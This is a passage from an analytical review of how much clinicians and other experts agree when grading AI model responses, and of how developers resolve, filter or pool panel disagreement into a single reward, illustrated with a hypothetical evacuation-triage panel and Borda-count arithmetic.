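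Averaging three psychiatrists' ratings raises 0.269 to 0.525, the figure the researchers report. By the same formula, averaging nine psychiatrists' ratings would raise it to about 0.77, or "excellent". The individual psychiatrists would disagree as much as before, and the higher figure would mean only that another nine from the same population would produce a similar average.

Psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations, with an average deviation of 0.602 points. Suicidal thoughts (0.598) and self-harm (0.566) came next, although the paper emphasises these two as the areas of greatest disagreement. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD (0.461) was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but ten categories allow 45 such comparisons, so this is modest evidence that experts agree least where the stakes are highest.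 The psychiatrists disagreed often but usually not by much, as the average deviations were only about half a point on a five-point scale.

The researchers interviewed each psychiatrist after the rating. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt the user and was fairly content with a response that avoided this. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold response could fail because the person might close the chat. Psychiatrist C emphasised culture and circumstances, and wanted the model to be explicit about its limits because a model cannot determine how isolated a user is or whom they could turn to.

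Their boundary ratings fit these descriptions well. C gave a high score only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few responses did, and C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. A thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy. When A gave a response 4 for boundaries, C gave it 2 in 96% of cases (163 of 170), which is too regular a pattern to come from carelessness.

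Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which the researchers describe as worse than chance. They say that when one psychiatrist scored high, others systematically scored low, but alpha can be negative without this pattern. Suppose psychiatrist A gave every response 4 and psychiatrist C gave every response 2. Their ratings of the same response would always differ, whereas two ratings picked at random would match half the time. Alpha would therefore be close to −1, even though neither psychiatrist's scores rose when the other's fell. The actual negative figure mostly reflects the gap between their standards, which averaged 1.7 points.

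It is less certain that the three philosophies explain the rest of the disagreement. With one psychiatrist for each philosophy, the researchers cannot separate a philosophy from a personal habit. The psychiatrists described their approaches after giving the ratings, so they may have rationalised their scores, and nobody rated a response twice. Jafari and colleagues also describe the harm scales inconsistently, first stating that 5 is always the best score and later treating a high score as more harm. C's averages of 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood fit their picture of C as the strictest of the three only if a high score means more harm. If 5 was the best score, C thought nearly every response was safe. The boundaries result does not depend on how the harm scales are read.

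### Clinicians who agreed about suicide risk

Clinicians can agree about AI responses to suicidal users under other conditions. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) validated VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots treat users who may be at risk of suicide. Two psychologists, two counsellors and two family therapists graded 90 simulated conversations between a chatbot and an AI playing the user, with three clinicians grading each conversation.

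The clinicians assessed five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour, such as whether it confirmed the user's risk and whether it guided the user to human care. They completed a 30-item form, and their answers determined whether each aspect was rated as best practice, suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm, potentially very harmful, or not relevant.

Alpha was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.82. All three clinicians agreed on 74.7% of the 450 verdicts, and two outvoted the third in all but one of the rest. The most common disagreement, in 63 of 229 conflicting pairs of verdicts, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". One cause is that a single serious fault decides the verdict. If one clinician thinks a vague question about safety was clear enough and another does not, their verdicts can fall at opposite ends of the scale even though they agree about everything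 else in the conversation.

The 2–1 splits seem to reflect individual differences in applying the form more than differences between professions, although six clinicians are too few to say so with confidence. One psychologist and two counsellors or therapists graded each conversation. If psychologists had a philosophy of their own, the other two graders should often have outvoted them, but this happened in only 7 of 113 splits, compared with about 38 expected by chance. In the other 106, the two counsellors or therapists disagreed with each other.

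All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed VERA-MH. Bentley and colleagues, who also work for the company and own shares in it, acknowledge that a common culture and risk-management rules may have inflated agreement. The clinicians also had intensive training, and the researchers gave them feedback after every 30 conversations. The result may not hold for clinicians elsewhere who use the form without that preparation.

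### Why the results differ

Each of these figures comes from clinicians judging AI output, but the clinicians were doing different things.

| Study | What the clinicians judged | Graders per item | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philipp and colleagues | Whether a short answer is correct | 10 | Kappa 0.61 |
| Philipp and colleagues | Whether the question is easy, medium or hard | 10 | Alpha 0.21 |
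| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether a response meets a criterion | Usually 2 | Kappa about 0.36 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Eight qualities, scored from 1 to 5 | 3 | Alpha 0.15 |
| Bentley and colleagues | Five aspects, graded with a 30-item form | 3 | Alpha 0.77 |

The German physicians give the clearest evidence that agreement depends on what experts are asked to judge. The same ten people, working without discussion or joint training, agreed fairly well on whether answers were correct and poorly on how hard the questions were. They could see a reference answer when they judged correctness, which must have helped them agree. Difficulty has no reference answer, and it probably depends on what each physician happens to know. Psychiatrist B told Jafari and colleagues in an interview that there is no objective test for a good response either.

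The rating scale affects the agreement statistics as well as the graders. In the VERA-MH study, pairs of clinicians gave the same verdict 83% of the time. Because they spread their verdicts over four categories, they would have agreed by chance only about 28% of the time, and their score after correcting for chance was 0.77. With two categories and HealthBench's pass rate, the same 83% would give a kappa of only 0.52. Much of the gap between HealthBench's 0.36 and VERA-MH's 0.77 therefore comes from the correction for chance, since HealthBench's physicians gave matching verdicts only about five percentage points less often than VERA-MH's clinicians.

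The share of disputed items depends partly on the number of graders, because each extra grader may disagree with the others. At least one of three clinicians dissented on 25% of the VERA-MH verdicts, and two physicians disagreed on about 22.5% of the HealthBench cases. Because VERA-MH had a third grader, its higher figure doesn't show that its clinicians agreed less.

The difference in rubrics is the most likely reason the psychiatrists agreed so much less than the VERA-MH clinicians. The factors above don't explain the gap, since both groups used several categories and had three graders per item. Jafari and colleagues asked how well a response handled boundaries but didn't specify whether it needed an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, and the psychiatrists disagreed about that. The VERA-MH rubric classifies a missing reminder as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm,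 so A and C could both have applied that rule, whatever they thought of it.

*Case-Specific Rubrics* offers limited evidence on how much clinicians agree when each uses their own rubric. Each clinician's rubric was used to rank the same ten outputs for each case, and the typical correlation between two clinicians' rankings (Kendall's tau) was between 0.38 and 0.57. This means the rankings put any two outputs in the same order about 69–79% of the time. High agreement therefore seems to come more from sharing a rubric than from having one.

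An experiment with AI graders loosely supports this. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two models that graded the severity of 171 test items without a rubric agreed with a kappa of 0.18, and two models with a rubric reached 0.66. The pairs used different models, so the rubric may not explain the whole gap. AI graders may also follow written rules more literally than doctors do.

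Borgohain and Mariathas found some contrary evidence. Physicians disagreed more about HealthBench criteria that call for a value judgement than about factual ones, but the type of criterion explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement. Their data covered 34 criteria, most of which called for value judgements, so they could not test what a form as specific as VERA-MH's would achieve.

The choice of graders probably mattered too. Jafari and colleagues looked for psychiatrists who differed from each other, while the VERA-MH clinicians had the same employer and received feedback as they worked. A better comparison would give the VERA-MH form to the three psychiatrists and the eight open-ended scales to Spring Health's clinicians. High agreement among the psychiatrists would suggest that the rubric was the main cause, while high agreement among Spring Health's clinicians would suggest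 that it was selection and training.

How much experts agree can also depend on which model they are rating. When the psychiatrists rated boundaries, the average deviation was 0.92 points for GPT-5's responses and 0.76 for Grok-4's. In training for the VERA-MH study, clinicians rated chatbots less consistently when the answers were longer and more complicated. A developer that measured agreement on one model should therefore measure it again on the next.

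### Sorting a dispute

A developer needs to know why its panel disagrees, as well as how often, to decide what to do about it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* distinguishes noise, which comes from mistakes or unclear guidelines, from disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experience. Mistakes appear to cause only a minority of disagreements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that people disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two datasets of preference comparisons, and that pure error explained fewer than a quarter of these disagreements. Those datasets were not medical, so the proportion could be different for clinicians.

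The easiest check is to ask panel members again. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators judged how the two sentences in each pair related to each other and explained each answer. Weeks later, they saw their own and each other's explanations and marked whether each made sense. If nobody who had given an answer still stood by it, the researchers classed it as an error. The first round took each annotator about 26 hours for 500 items and the second about 15, so a developer might check only a sample of disputes. The same check would show how consistent panel members are, which can't be determined from the HealthBench data or the psychiatrists' ratings. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) explains that people who hold different views can also express them inconsistently, so one dispute may involve both real disagreement and inconsistency.

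If both panel members stand by their answers, the developer can ask what each assumed. On the evacuation flight, a clinician may choose the patient with the most to gain because she assumes another plane will come tomorrow for the patient who is worst off. A humanitarian worker may assume there won't be one. The developer should add the missing fact to the case and ask both to judge it again. If they now agree, their disagreement was about the facts of the case.

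If the clinician and the humanitarian worker still disagree, the developer can change the case to see whether their choices follow the reasons they gave. For example, it could raise the worst-off patient's chance of surviving with the flight from 10% to 60%. A clinician who cares about benefit should then be more willing to give that patient the seat, while a humanitarian worker who cares about need should have been willing before the change. If both choose as their reasons predict across several such cases, they have a framework disagreement.

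| Type of dispute | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A panel member withdraws her answer when she sees it again | Correct the answer, and retrain her if it keeps happening |
| Missing information | The members agree once they have the same facts and read the instructions in the same way | Complete the case or clarify the instructions, then collect new judgements |
| Framework disagreement | The members still differ, and each is consistent across new cases | Record both answers with their reasons, and decide openly how much each should count |

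Some disputes will be of more than one type, so the developer should correct errors and fill gaps before concluding that the remaining disagreement is philosophical. It also helps to let panel members decline to answer, because otherwise they would have to guess, and some of the guesses would look like differences of opinion. The German physicians could abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge, and the typical physician did so for about 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest.

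Clarifying the instructions is the riskiest of these remedies, because it can hide a framework disagreement. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends better instructions both when the existing ones are incomplete and when the answer depends on people's values. In the first case the developer is explaining what it meant to ask, but in the second it is telling panel members which answer to give. If it told the panel always to favour the patient with the most to gain, the humanitarian workers could follow the rule and agreement would rise towards 100%, even though none of them had changed their minds about who should get the seat.

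## Settling disagreement before training

Correcting errors and filling in missing facts will settle some of a panel's disagreements but not all. A developer can keep the rest or try to resolve them into one judgement before training. To resolve them, it might let a senior expert decide, run several rounds of anonymous answers or have the panel meet. It could also keep only the items on which enough members agree, or ask the panel to agree on principles instead of verdicts.

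Such procedures face two common objections. People may agree because of others' rank or confidence, with nurses deferring to physicians and field staff to headquarters. Discarding disputed items may also remove the hard cases where a model most needs guidance.

### Adjudication by a senior expert

In adjudication, at least two people judge each item independently, and another person, usually more senior, decides the items they disagree on. This takes little of the senior expert's time. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, used adjudication to create the answer key for a test of 46 AI models. The test consists of 150 invented statements, attributed to refugees, about needs that aid had not met.

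Two people experienced in coding humanitarian interviews chose the main need in each statement from nine categories, such as food, medical treatment and physical safety. When they differed, a lead researcher read the statement and both coders' reasons and made the final choice. The coders disagreed on eight of the 150 statements, or 5.3% (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.938). Most of these disagreements involved the categories "Other" and "Inclusivity", which covers discrimination and exclusion.

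The coders' shared codebook had settled many possible disputes in advance. If a clinic turned a refugee away because of her ethnicity, one coder might see a medical need and another discrimination. The codebook classifies this as discrimination, so whoever wrote it may have decided more cases than the adjudicator did. The coders also only had to decide what a speaker needed most, and they would probably have disagreed more about which of several speakers to help first.

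A different adjudicator might have settled the eight disputed answers in a way that changed which model came first. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the answer key 92.6% of the time and GPT-5.4 matched it 90.7% of the time, a gap of about three statements. The study is a preprint from KoboToolbox, a humanitarian data platform that has an interest in the results because it has developed its own AI coding feature. One of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.6, also helped to write the statements.

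Adjudication is designed to let the senior person decide. This is reasonable when the dispute is about how to apply a codebook, since the senior person may know it better and others can check the decision against the coders' written reasons. It's harder to justify when the dispute is about values. A senior surgeon and a veteran aid coordinator, for example, might give the same evacuation seat to different patients. A developer could have both adjudicate the same sample of disputes. If their decisions often differ, choosing the adjudicator means choosing whose values settle the disputes.

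Adjudication at least keeps the hard cases. If Marston and colleagues had dropped the eight disputed statements, most of the lost examples would have come from the two categories that the models also handled poorly. Of the 14 models they examined closely, none was consistently good at recognising needs outside the listed categories, and six tended to classify discrimination as a lack of the service the speaker had been denied. If a clinic was turning people away, an aid organisation relying on such a model might mistakenly send it more medicine.

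### Delphi rounds and face-to-face discussion

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect expert opinion without the pressures of a meeting. A facilitator asks each panel member the same questions privately, then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons. Members can then revise their answers. The process repeats until the answers stop changing or reach a level of agreement the facilitator set at the start.

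Suppose the triage panel rates how appropriate it would be for the model to recommend the worst-off patient, on a scale from 1 to 9. The six clinicians each answer 3, the three ethicists 6 and the two humanitarian workers 9. The facilitator reports the median, which is 3. The answers are anonymous, so a nurse on the panel can safely disagree with the surgeon.

Anonymity hides members' rank, but the largest profession can still determine the median. As long as all six clinicians answer 3, the median of the 11 answers will be 3, whatever the other five members say. The humanitarian workers would be told that their view is far from the group's, and might move towards the group's view for that reason alone. The facilitator could instead report a median for each profession (3, 6 and 9), which would show that the disagreement is between professions rather than between one individual and the group.

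In a face-to-face discussion, people can question each other and propose something new, such as a lottery, or point out that one patient could travel by road. But rank and confidence have the most influence here. Fred Strodtbeck and colleagues reported in 1957 that mock jurors with higher-status jobs talked more and had more influence. A nurse in a field hospital may also hesitate to disagree with a surgeon they have to work with the next morning.

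A developer can reduce the pressure by having members vote privately before and after the meeting, asking junior members to speak first and choosing a facilitator who doesn't supervise any of them. A few weeks later, it could also give members a new case that depends on the same issue. Members who were persuaded by the arguments should apply their new view, while those who merely gave in will probably return to their old one. If many return to their old view, the developer shouldn't treat the meeting's verdict as a consensus.

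Both methods work best when people can resolve the dispute by learning something from each other. Borgohain and Mariathas cite medical data research that distinguishes disagreements adjudication can resolve from those it cannot. If people already understand each other's reasons and still disagree, more rounds may only wear them down.

### Keeping only what people agree on

Filtering by agreement requires no discussion. The developer collects judgements, sets a threshold and discards whatever falls below it. HealthBench has a subset built this way, based on 34 "consensus criteria" that each apply across many conversations. An OpenAI chart labels this subset "Validated by 2+ Physicians", and *RubricsTree* (2026) describes the criteria as behaviours on which the physician panel strongly agreed, such as referring emergencies to urgent care.

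A conversation qualifies for the subset if at least one consensus criterion that awards points applies to it. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) reports that 3,671 conversations qualified. The full test has 5,000, so the filter left out 1,329, or about 27%. Some of those may have been left out only because none of the 34 criteria fitted them, not because physicians disagreed about them. The filter removed a far larger share of the criteria, because the subset drops every criterion a physician wrote for one patient's situation.

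Filtering helps training because a model learns little from a response whose reward depends on which physician graded it. *RubricsTree* gave this reason for training a model on conversations from the consensus subset, although it scored the responses with its own rubrics. It calls the consensus criteria "deterministic, unambiguous", but Borgohain and Mariathas report that the physicians who applied them disagreed on 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals and 30.0% of those about seeking more context. It is easier to agree that a model should send emergencies to hospital than to agree that a particular response did so clearly enough.

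Agreed criteria may also leave a model with little to learn. The seven models in OpenAI's chart, all from 2025 or earlier, scored 83% to 93% on the consensus subset and 32% to 60% on the full test. Under GRPO, which compares a model's responses with each other, a criterion that every response meets has no effect.

Whether filtering out disputed cases removes the hard ones depends on what makes them hard. If OpenAI had dropped every disputed HealthBench case among those that physicians had tagged for uncertainty, about 59% of the dropped cases would have been conversations with missing context or unclear wording. A model needs practice with such conversations because patients often leave out important facts, but the developer could also rewrite many of them and collect new judgements.

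For conflicts of value, however, a developer that required more than 70% agreement would discard nearly half of the cases that Chandak and colleagues put to American physicians. The triage panel's comparisons show how such a filter can affect a single case when the developer keeps only those on which at least 75% of the panel agrees.

| Comparison | Clinicians who agree | Ethicists who agree | Humanitarian workers who agree | Whole panel | Kept? |
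|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 55% | No |
| A is better than C | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 55% | No |
| B is better than C | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 82% | Yes |

The filter removes all the panel's judgements about response A, which was both the most popular first choice and the most disputed. The model still has to answer the question, so how often it recommends A depends on the leaning it already had. Nobody pressured the humanitarian workers, but the developer invited only two of them, and they were outvoted on the only comparison that remains.

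### Agreeing on principles instead of verdicts

People who disagree about a case may still agree on a rule. Anthropic's Constitutional AI trains a model with a written list of principles, called a constitution. An AI model chooses which of two responses better fits a principle, and its choices serve as preference comparisons. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public to write the principles.

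The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used a platform called Polis to vote on statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own after voting on at least 30. They contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers removed or merged duplicates and removed nonsense, hateful remarks and anything a constitution couldn't change, such as a demand that the AI report crimes, which left 275 statements.

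Software then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement received a score for "group-aware consensus":

score = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

Statements needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution, equivalent to roughly 85% support in both groups (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72). A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 70% in the smaller one scores only 0.67 and fails, though about 86% of all participants agree with it. Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and the researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had the same number, so they did not choose 0.723 as a measure of sufficient agreement.

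*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. The objection is partly right. A large minority that votes differently from everyone else can block a statement, which it could not do under simple majority rule, but a small minority gets this protection only if the software identifies it as a group. Wheelchair users who vote like other people on most questions would not form a separate group, so the others could outvote them on accessibility.

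Adding groups would give more people a veto but make agreement rarer. With three groups, 85% support in each gives a score of only 0.61. If each profession on the triage panel counted as a group, all three comparisons would score zero, because at least one profession unanimously rejects each one. Protecting small groups from the majority therefore means losing more of the hard cases.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about as well as the other model in language and mathematics. The researchers did not directly measure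 how well either model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet tested how closely such models follow a particular principle.

They also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflicted. This is a serious gap for a panel of professionals. All 11 members of the triage panel could endorse "choose the response that treats patients most fairly" and still disagree about who should get the seat. The AI would then have to choose a meaning of "fairly", and the panel might never find out which.

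OpenAI avoided some of this vagueness by asking people about specific responses. When it published an earlier version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, it mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise that followed, with about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their own language. Each person reviewed between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four responses to each, gave reasons and wrote rubric items.

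OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. A researcher and an automated system separately proposed changes to resolve these disagreements, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept.

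According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience on any topic, provided it doesn't manipulatively exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups. Many participants also wanted to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. A large share of participants supported erotica for consenting adults, and OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change until it had done more work on safeguards. Another secondary account, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), reports the same decisions.

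OpenAI's reason for refusing tailored political content is fair, since people judging one response at a time can't easily see what millions of such responses would do. But the exercise was a consultation, and OpenAI had the final say. It concentrated on preferences that participants shared, left their disagreements for later research and did not check its final proposals with them. OpenAI says in a later document, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

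Neither project recruited people as clinicians, ethicists or aid workers. The two projects show that a developer can turn public input into written rules, but they do not show that professionals with conflicting duties would agree on rules specific enough to settle a case.

### Recording the dissents

A developer that needs one verdict can still record who disagreed and why, as courts do when they publish dissenting opinions. This partly answers both objections, because a nurse who gave way in the meeting can still have her reasons recorded, and the developer can find the hard cases it filtered out.

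The humanitarian benchmark preserves some of this information even though each case has a single official answer. The coders chose a main need and also rated how relevant each of the other categories was. A model that chose an important secondary need received half credit. For the refugee whom the clinic turned away, the official answer could be discrimination while the ratings still showed that she needed a doctor.

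For the evacuation case, the record might show that six clinicians preferred A to B because more people survive when seats go to those with the most to gain, while the other five members preferred B. It could also include what would change each member's mind, such as a second flight. The developer could then test the finished model on disputed cases and ask dissenters to review its answers, or reopen the verdict if conditions changed.

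A recorded dissent has no effect on the model if the developer trains only on the verdict. Detailed records can also undo the anonymity that made it safe to disagree. The triage panel has only two humanitarian workers, so a note that "one humanitarian worker objected" would give their employer an even chance of guessing who it was.

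## What happens when all judgements are pooled into one reward

Developers can train a model without first settling a panel's disagreements. They usually put everyone's comparisons into one dataset, without recording who made them, and fit a single reward model to it. This pooled reward gives each response only one score, so fitting it also acts as an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's judgements into one ranking. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training can amount to a particular voting rule even when its designers meant to stay neutral. In the simplest case, that rule is the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in 18th-century France.

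### From comparisons to a Borda score

Statisticians call the reward model's formula for predicting choices the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the chance that a person prefers response x to response y as σ(r(x) − r(y)), where r(x) and r(y) are the two scores and σ(t) is short for 1 / (1 + e^−t). Training looks for the scores that make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = sum over all comparisons of log(1 + e^−(r(preferred) − r(rejected)))

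The log is the natural logarithm. A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred response scores two points higher and 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

Suppose the panel compares every pair of candidate responses equally often and the reward model can give each response any score. Write p(x, y) for the share of the panel that prefers x to y. When r(x) rises slightly, each other response y changes the loss in proportion to σ(r(x) − r(y)) − p(x, y), the predicted share minus the actual one. At the best fit these differences cancel out, so for every response x

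sum over y of σ(r(x) − r(y)) = sum over y of p(x, y)

Dividing the right-hand side by the number of other candidates gives the Borda score of x, which is how often people prefer x to another candidate drawn at random. If y also ranges over x itself, both sides increase by ½, and the left-hand side becomes the same increasing function of r(x) for every response. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

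*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied this result to training on human feedback. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

### Counting the evacuation case

On the triage panel, six clinicians rank the responses A, B, C, three ethicists rank them B, C, A, and two humanitarian workers rank them C, B, A. Six of the 11 members put A first, and it beats both B and C by 6 to 5. The Borda count gives a response one point each time a member ranks it above another response, so B wins with 14 points, ahead of A with 12 and C with 7.

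| Response | Points from clinicians | From ethicists | From humanitarian workers | Total | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (most to gain) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 55% | 0.64 |
| B (refer to local team) | 6 | 6 | 2 | 14 | 64% | 0.89 |
| C (worst off) | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 32% | 0 |

The last column gives the scores that minimise the loss, with C set to zero because only the differences between scores matter. B scores highest, although most of the panel prefers A to B.

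The fitted scores imply that 56% of people would prefer B to A, but only 45% of the panel did. They also overstate the preference for A over C (65% against an actual 55%) and understate the preference for B over C (71% against 82%). No scores could match all three results, because A's lead over C in score must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Training therefore produces the scores with the smallest total loss.

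Reinforcement learning can then widen the gap. If the model starts out equally likely to give each response, and the setting that controls how strongly training favours higher rewards is 10, the trained model would in theory give response B about 93% of the time.

Some developers replace the comparisons for each pair of responses with the majority's verdict before they fit the reward, as Lyu and colleagues did with their three physicians. Halpern and colleagues report that this is common in prominent systems, whose developers treat the minority's answers as noise. The fitted reward then ranks responses by how many pairs each one wins, which is called the Copeland rule. A wins two pairs, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first.

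The relabelled data are exactly what the developer would have collected by asking only the clinicians. Relabelling determines whether the model favours a particular patient or refers the question to someone else, though an engineer might regard it as routine data cleaning.

### Which responses the panel compares

B earned nine of its 14 points by beating C, so its lead depends on how often C appears. Suppose the developer draws the two responses in each comparison independently, but draws some responses more often than others. The reward then follows a weighted Borda score, in which wins against responses drawn more often count for more. If C makes up less than one-seventh of the draws, A overtakes B. A developer that stopped showing C because few people liked it could therefore change the model's response from B to A.

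Adding a response can have the same effect. For example, the developer might include a paraphrase of A that everyone on the panel ranks just below the original.

| Response | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 23 |
| B | 14 | 19 |
| C | 7 | 12 |
| Paraphrase of A | – | 12 |

A now wins, though nobody has changed their mind about the patients. A gains 11 points because all 11 members prefer it to its paraphrase, while B gains only five, from the ethicists and humanitarian workers.

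This example is extreme because everyone agrees that the paraphrase is slightly worse. If the panel split evenly between the two versions, B would keep its lead, by 19 points to 17.5, and it would take five such paraphrases to put A ahead. But near-duplicates are common when a language model writes the candidates, since it tends to produce the same few answers in different words. The number of versions of an answer then affects its reward, even though that number depends more on the model that wrote them than on the panel's judgements.

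Developers can reduce the problem by giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that one such method works if people judge similar responses similarly and the developer has a suitable measure of similarity. Developers would need to choose that measure carefully for triage, where two responses might be identical except for the name of the patient who gets the seat.

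### When the reward model cannot score freely

A real reward model is one neural network that scores every response to every prompt, so changing it to fit one comparison also changes its other scores. This can break even the most basic guarantee of a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that a reward model can score one response below another even when everyone prefers the first, because the best overall fit may require getting that comparison wrong to match others. The proofs rely on specially constructed cases, so they don't show how often this happens.

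Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) examine what happens when a reward model can distinguish more responses in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. In their example, two-thirds of people prefer the first response to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. The group's preferences can form this cycle even if each person's preferences are consistent. A crude reward model that cannot tell the first response from the third gives them equal scores, so its scores don't reflect the two-to-one preference between them. A finer model can tell all three apart, but no set of scores can match all three majority preferences.

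A more detailed reward model captures more of what people disagree about, but it doesn't make those disagreements easier to fit into one score. Dong and colleagues tested this on synthetic data and three sets of real preferences, including preferences about sushi, and often found the smallest error at an intermediate level of detail. So a larger reward model would not necessarily represent a divided panel better.

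### What pooling does to a mixed panel

Under pooling, a profession's influence depends on how many of its members the developer invites. With n clinicians and the same five other members, A gets 2n points and B gets n + 8. They tie with eight clinicians, and A wins with nine. Adding three clinicians to the original six would therefore change the model's answer, even if all nine held the same views.

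The loss also gives every comparison equal weight, so a clinician who completes 300 has ten times the weight of an aid worker who has time for 30. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised case in which pooling has the same average effect as picking a panel member at random, with probability equal to their share of the comparisons, and doing what that person wants. Every member's view then has some influence, but a profession that supplies 5% of the comparisons has its preferences followed only 5% of the time.

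Pooling also favours answers that few people reject. Five members put A last and six put C last, but nobody put B last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda winners as compromises that no group strongly objects to, and note the classic criticism that the rule rewards blandness. Response B could be an acceptable compromise or just a bland answer. It respects the people who know the patients by referring the question to the local team, but if the staff member who asked is on that team, the model has only handed the question back to her. A compromise can also win only if it is among the candidates. If the developer had offered just A and C, the clinicians' preferred response would have received the higher pooled reward.

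Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that panel members can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. If three of the six clinicians dishonestly ranked B last, A would win with 12 points to B's 11 and C's 10. The tactic is risky. If all six tried it, C, the response they like least, would win with 13 points. Members who don't know how the others will vote may be safer answering honestly, but six colleagues from one hospital could easily coordinate.

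### When a mild majority outvotes an intense minority

A preference comparison does not record how much someone cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and prefer to read about things other than Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users but a serious loss for students who need the money.

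*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a numerical example. Suppose 70% of people value an option at 1 compared with doing nothing, and the other 30% value it at −10. The average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3, so the option makes people worse off overall. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 70% choose the option 73% of the time and the 30% almost never do. The option is therefore chosen 51% of the time overall, and the pooled reward ranks it above doing nothing. The ranking would be the same if the 30% valued the option at −1,000.

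When judgements are pooled into one reward, people who already reject an option every time cannot gain more influence by caring more about it. Aouad and colleagues conclude that, in the limit, pooling ignores the people with the strongest preferences. That goes too far, because in their own example these people still count as 30% of the voters and bring support for the option down from 73% to 51%.

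Pooled comparisons cannot distinguish indifference from deep division. Doctors would split about 50-50 on the feeding tube if they had no preference and picked at random, but also if half were convinced that inserting it was a grave wrong and the other half that withholding it was.

### How much welfare pooling can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss as a ratio called distortion. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average that training achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people could have been twice as well off on average.

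The worst case depends on how reliably people choose the response they value more. Gölz and colleagues assume that a person prefers x to y with probability σ(η × (u(x) − u(y))), where u is that person's utility and η (eta) measures reliability. When each person supplies one comparison and there are many candidate responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η ÷ 2) × (1 + e^−η) ÷ (1 − e^−η)

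The distortion from pooling is at most the square of this number if there is no limit on how far training can move the model. When η is large, pooling's worst-case distortion is at least about η, roughly double the unavoidable minimum.

| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Worst-case distortion no method can avoid | Upper limit for pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
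| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable answers make the problem worse. People choose the response they like less most often when they hardly care, so their mistakes carry information about how strongly they feel. At a very high η, someone with a slight preference chooses as consistently as someone whose life depends on the result.

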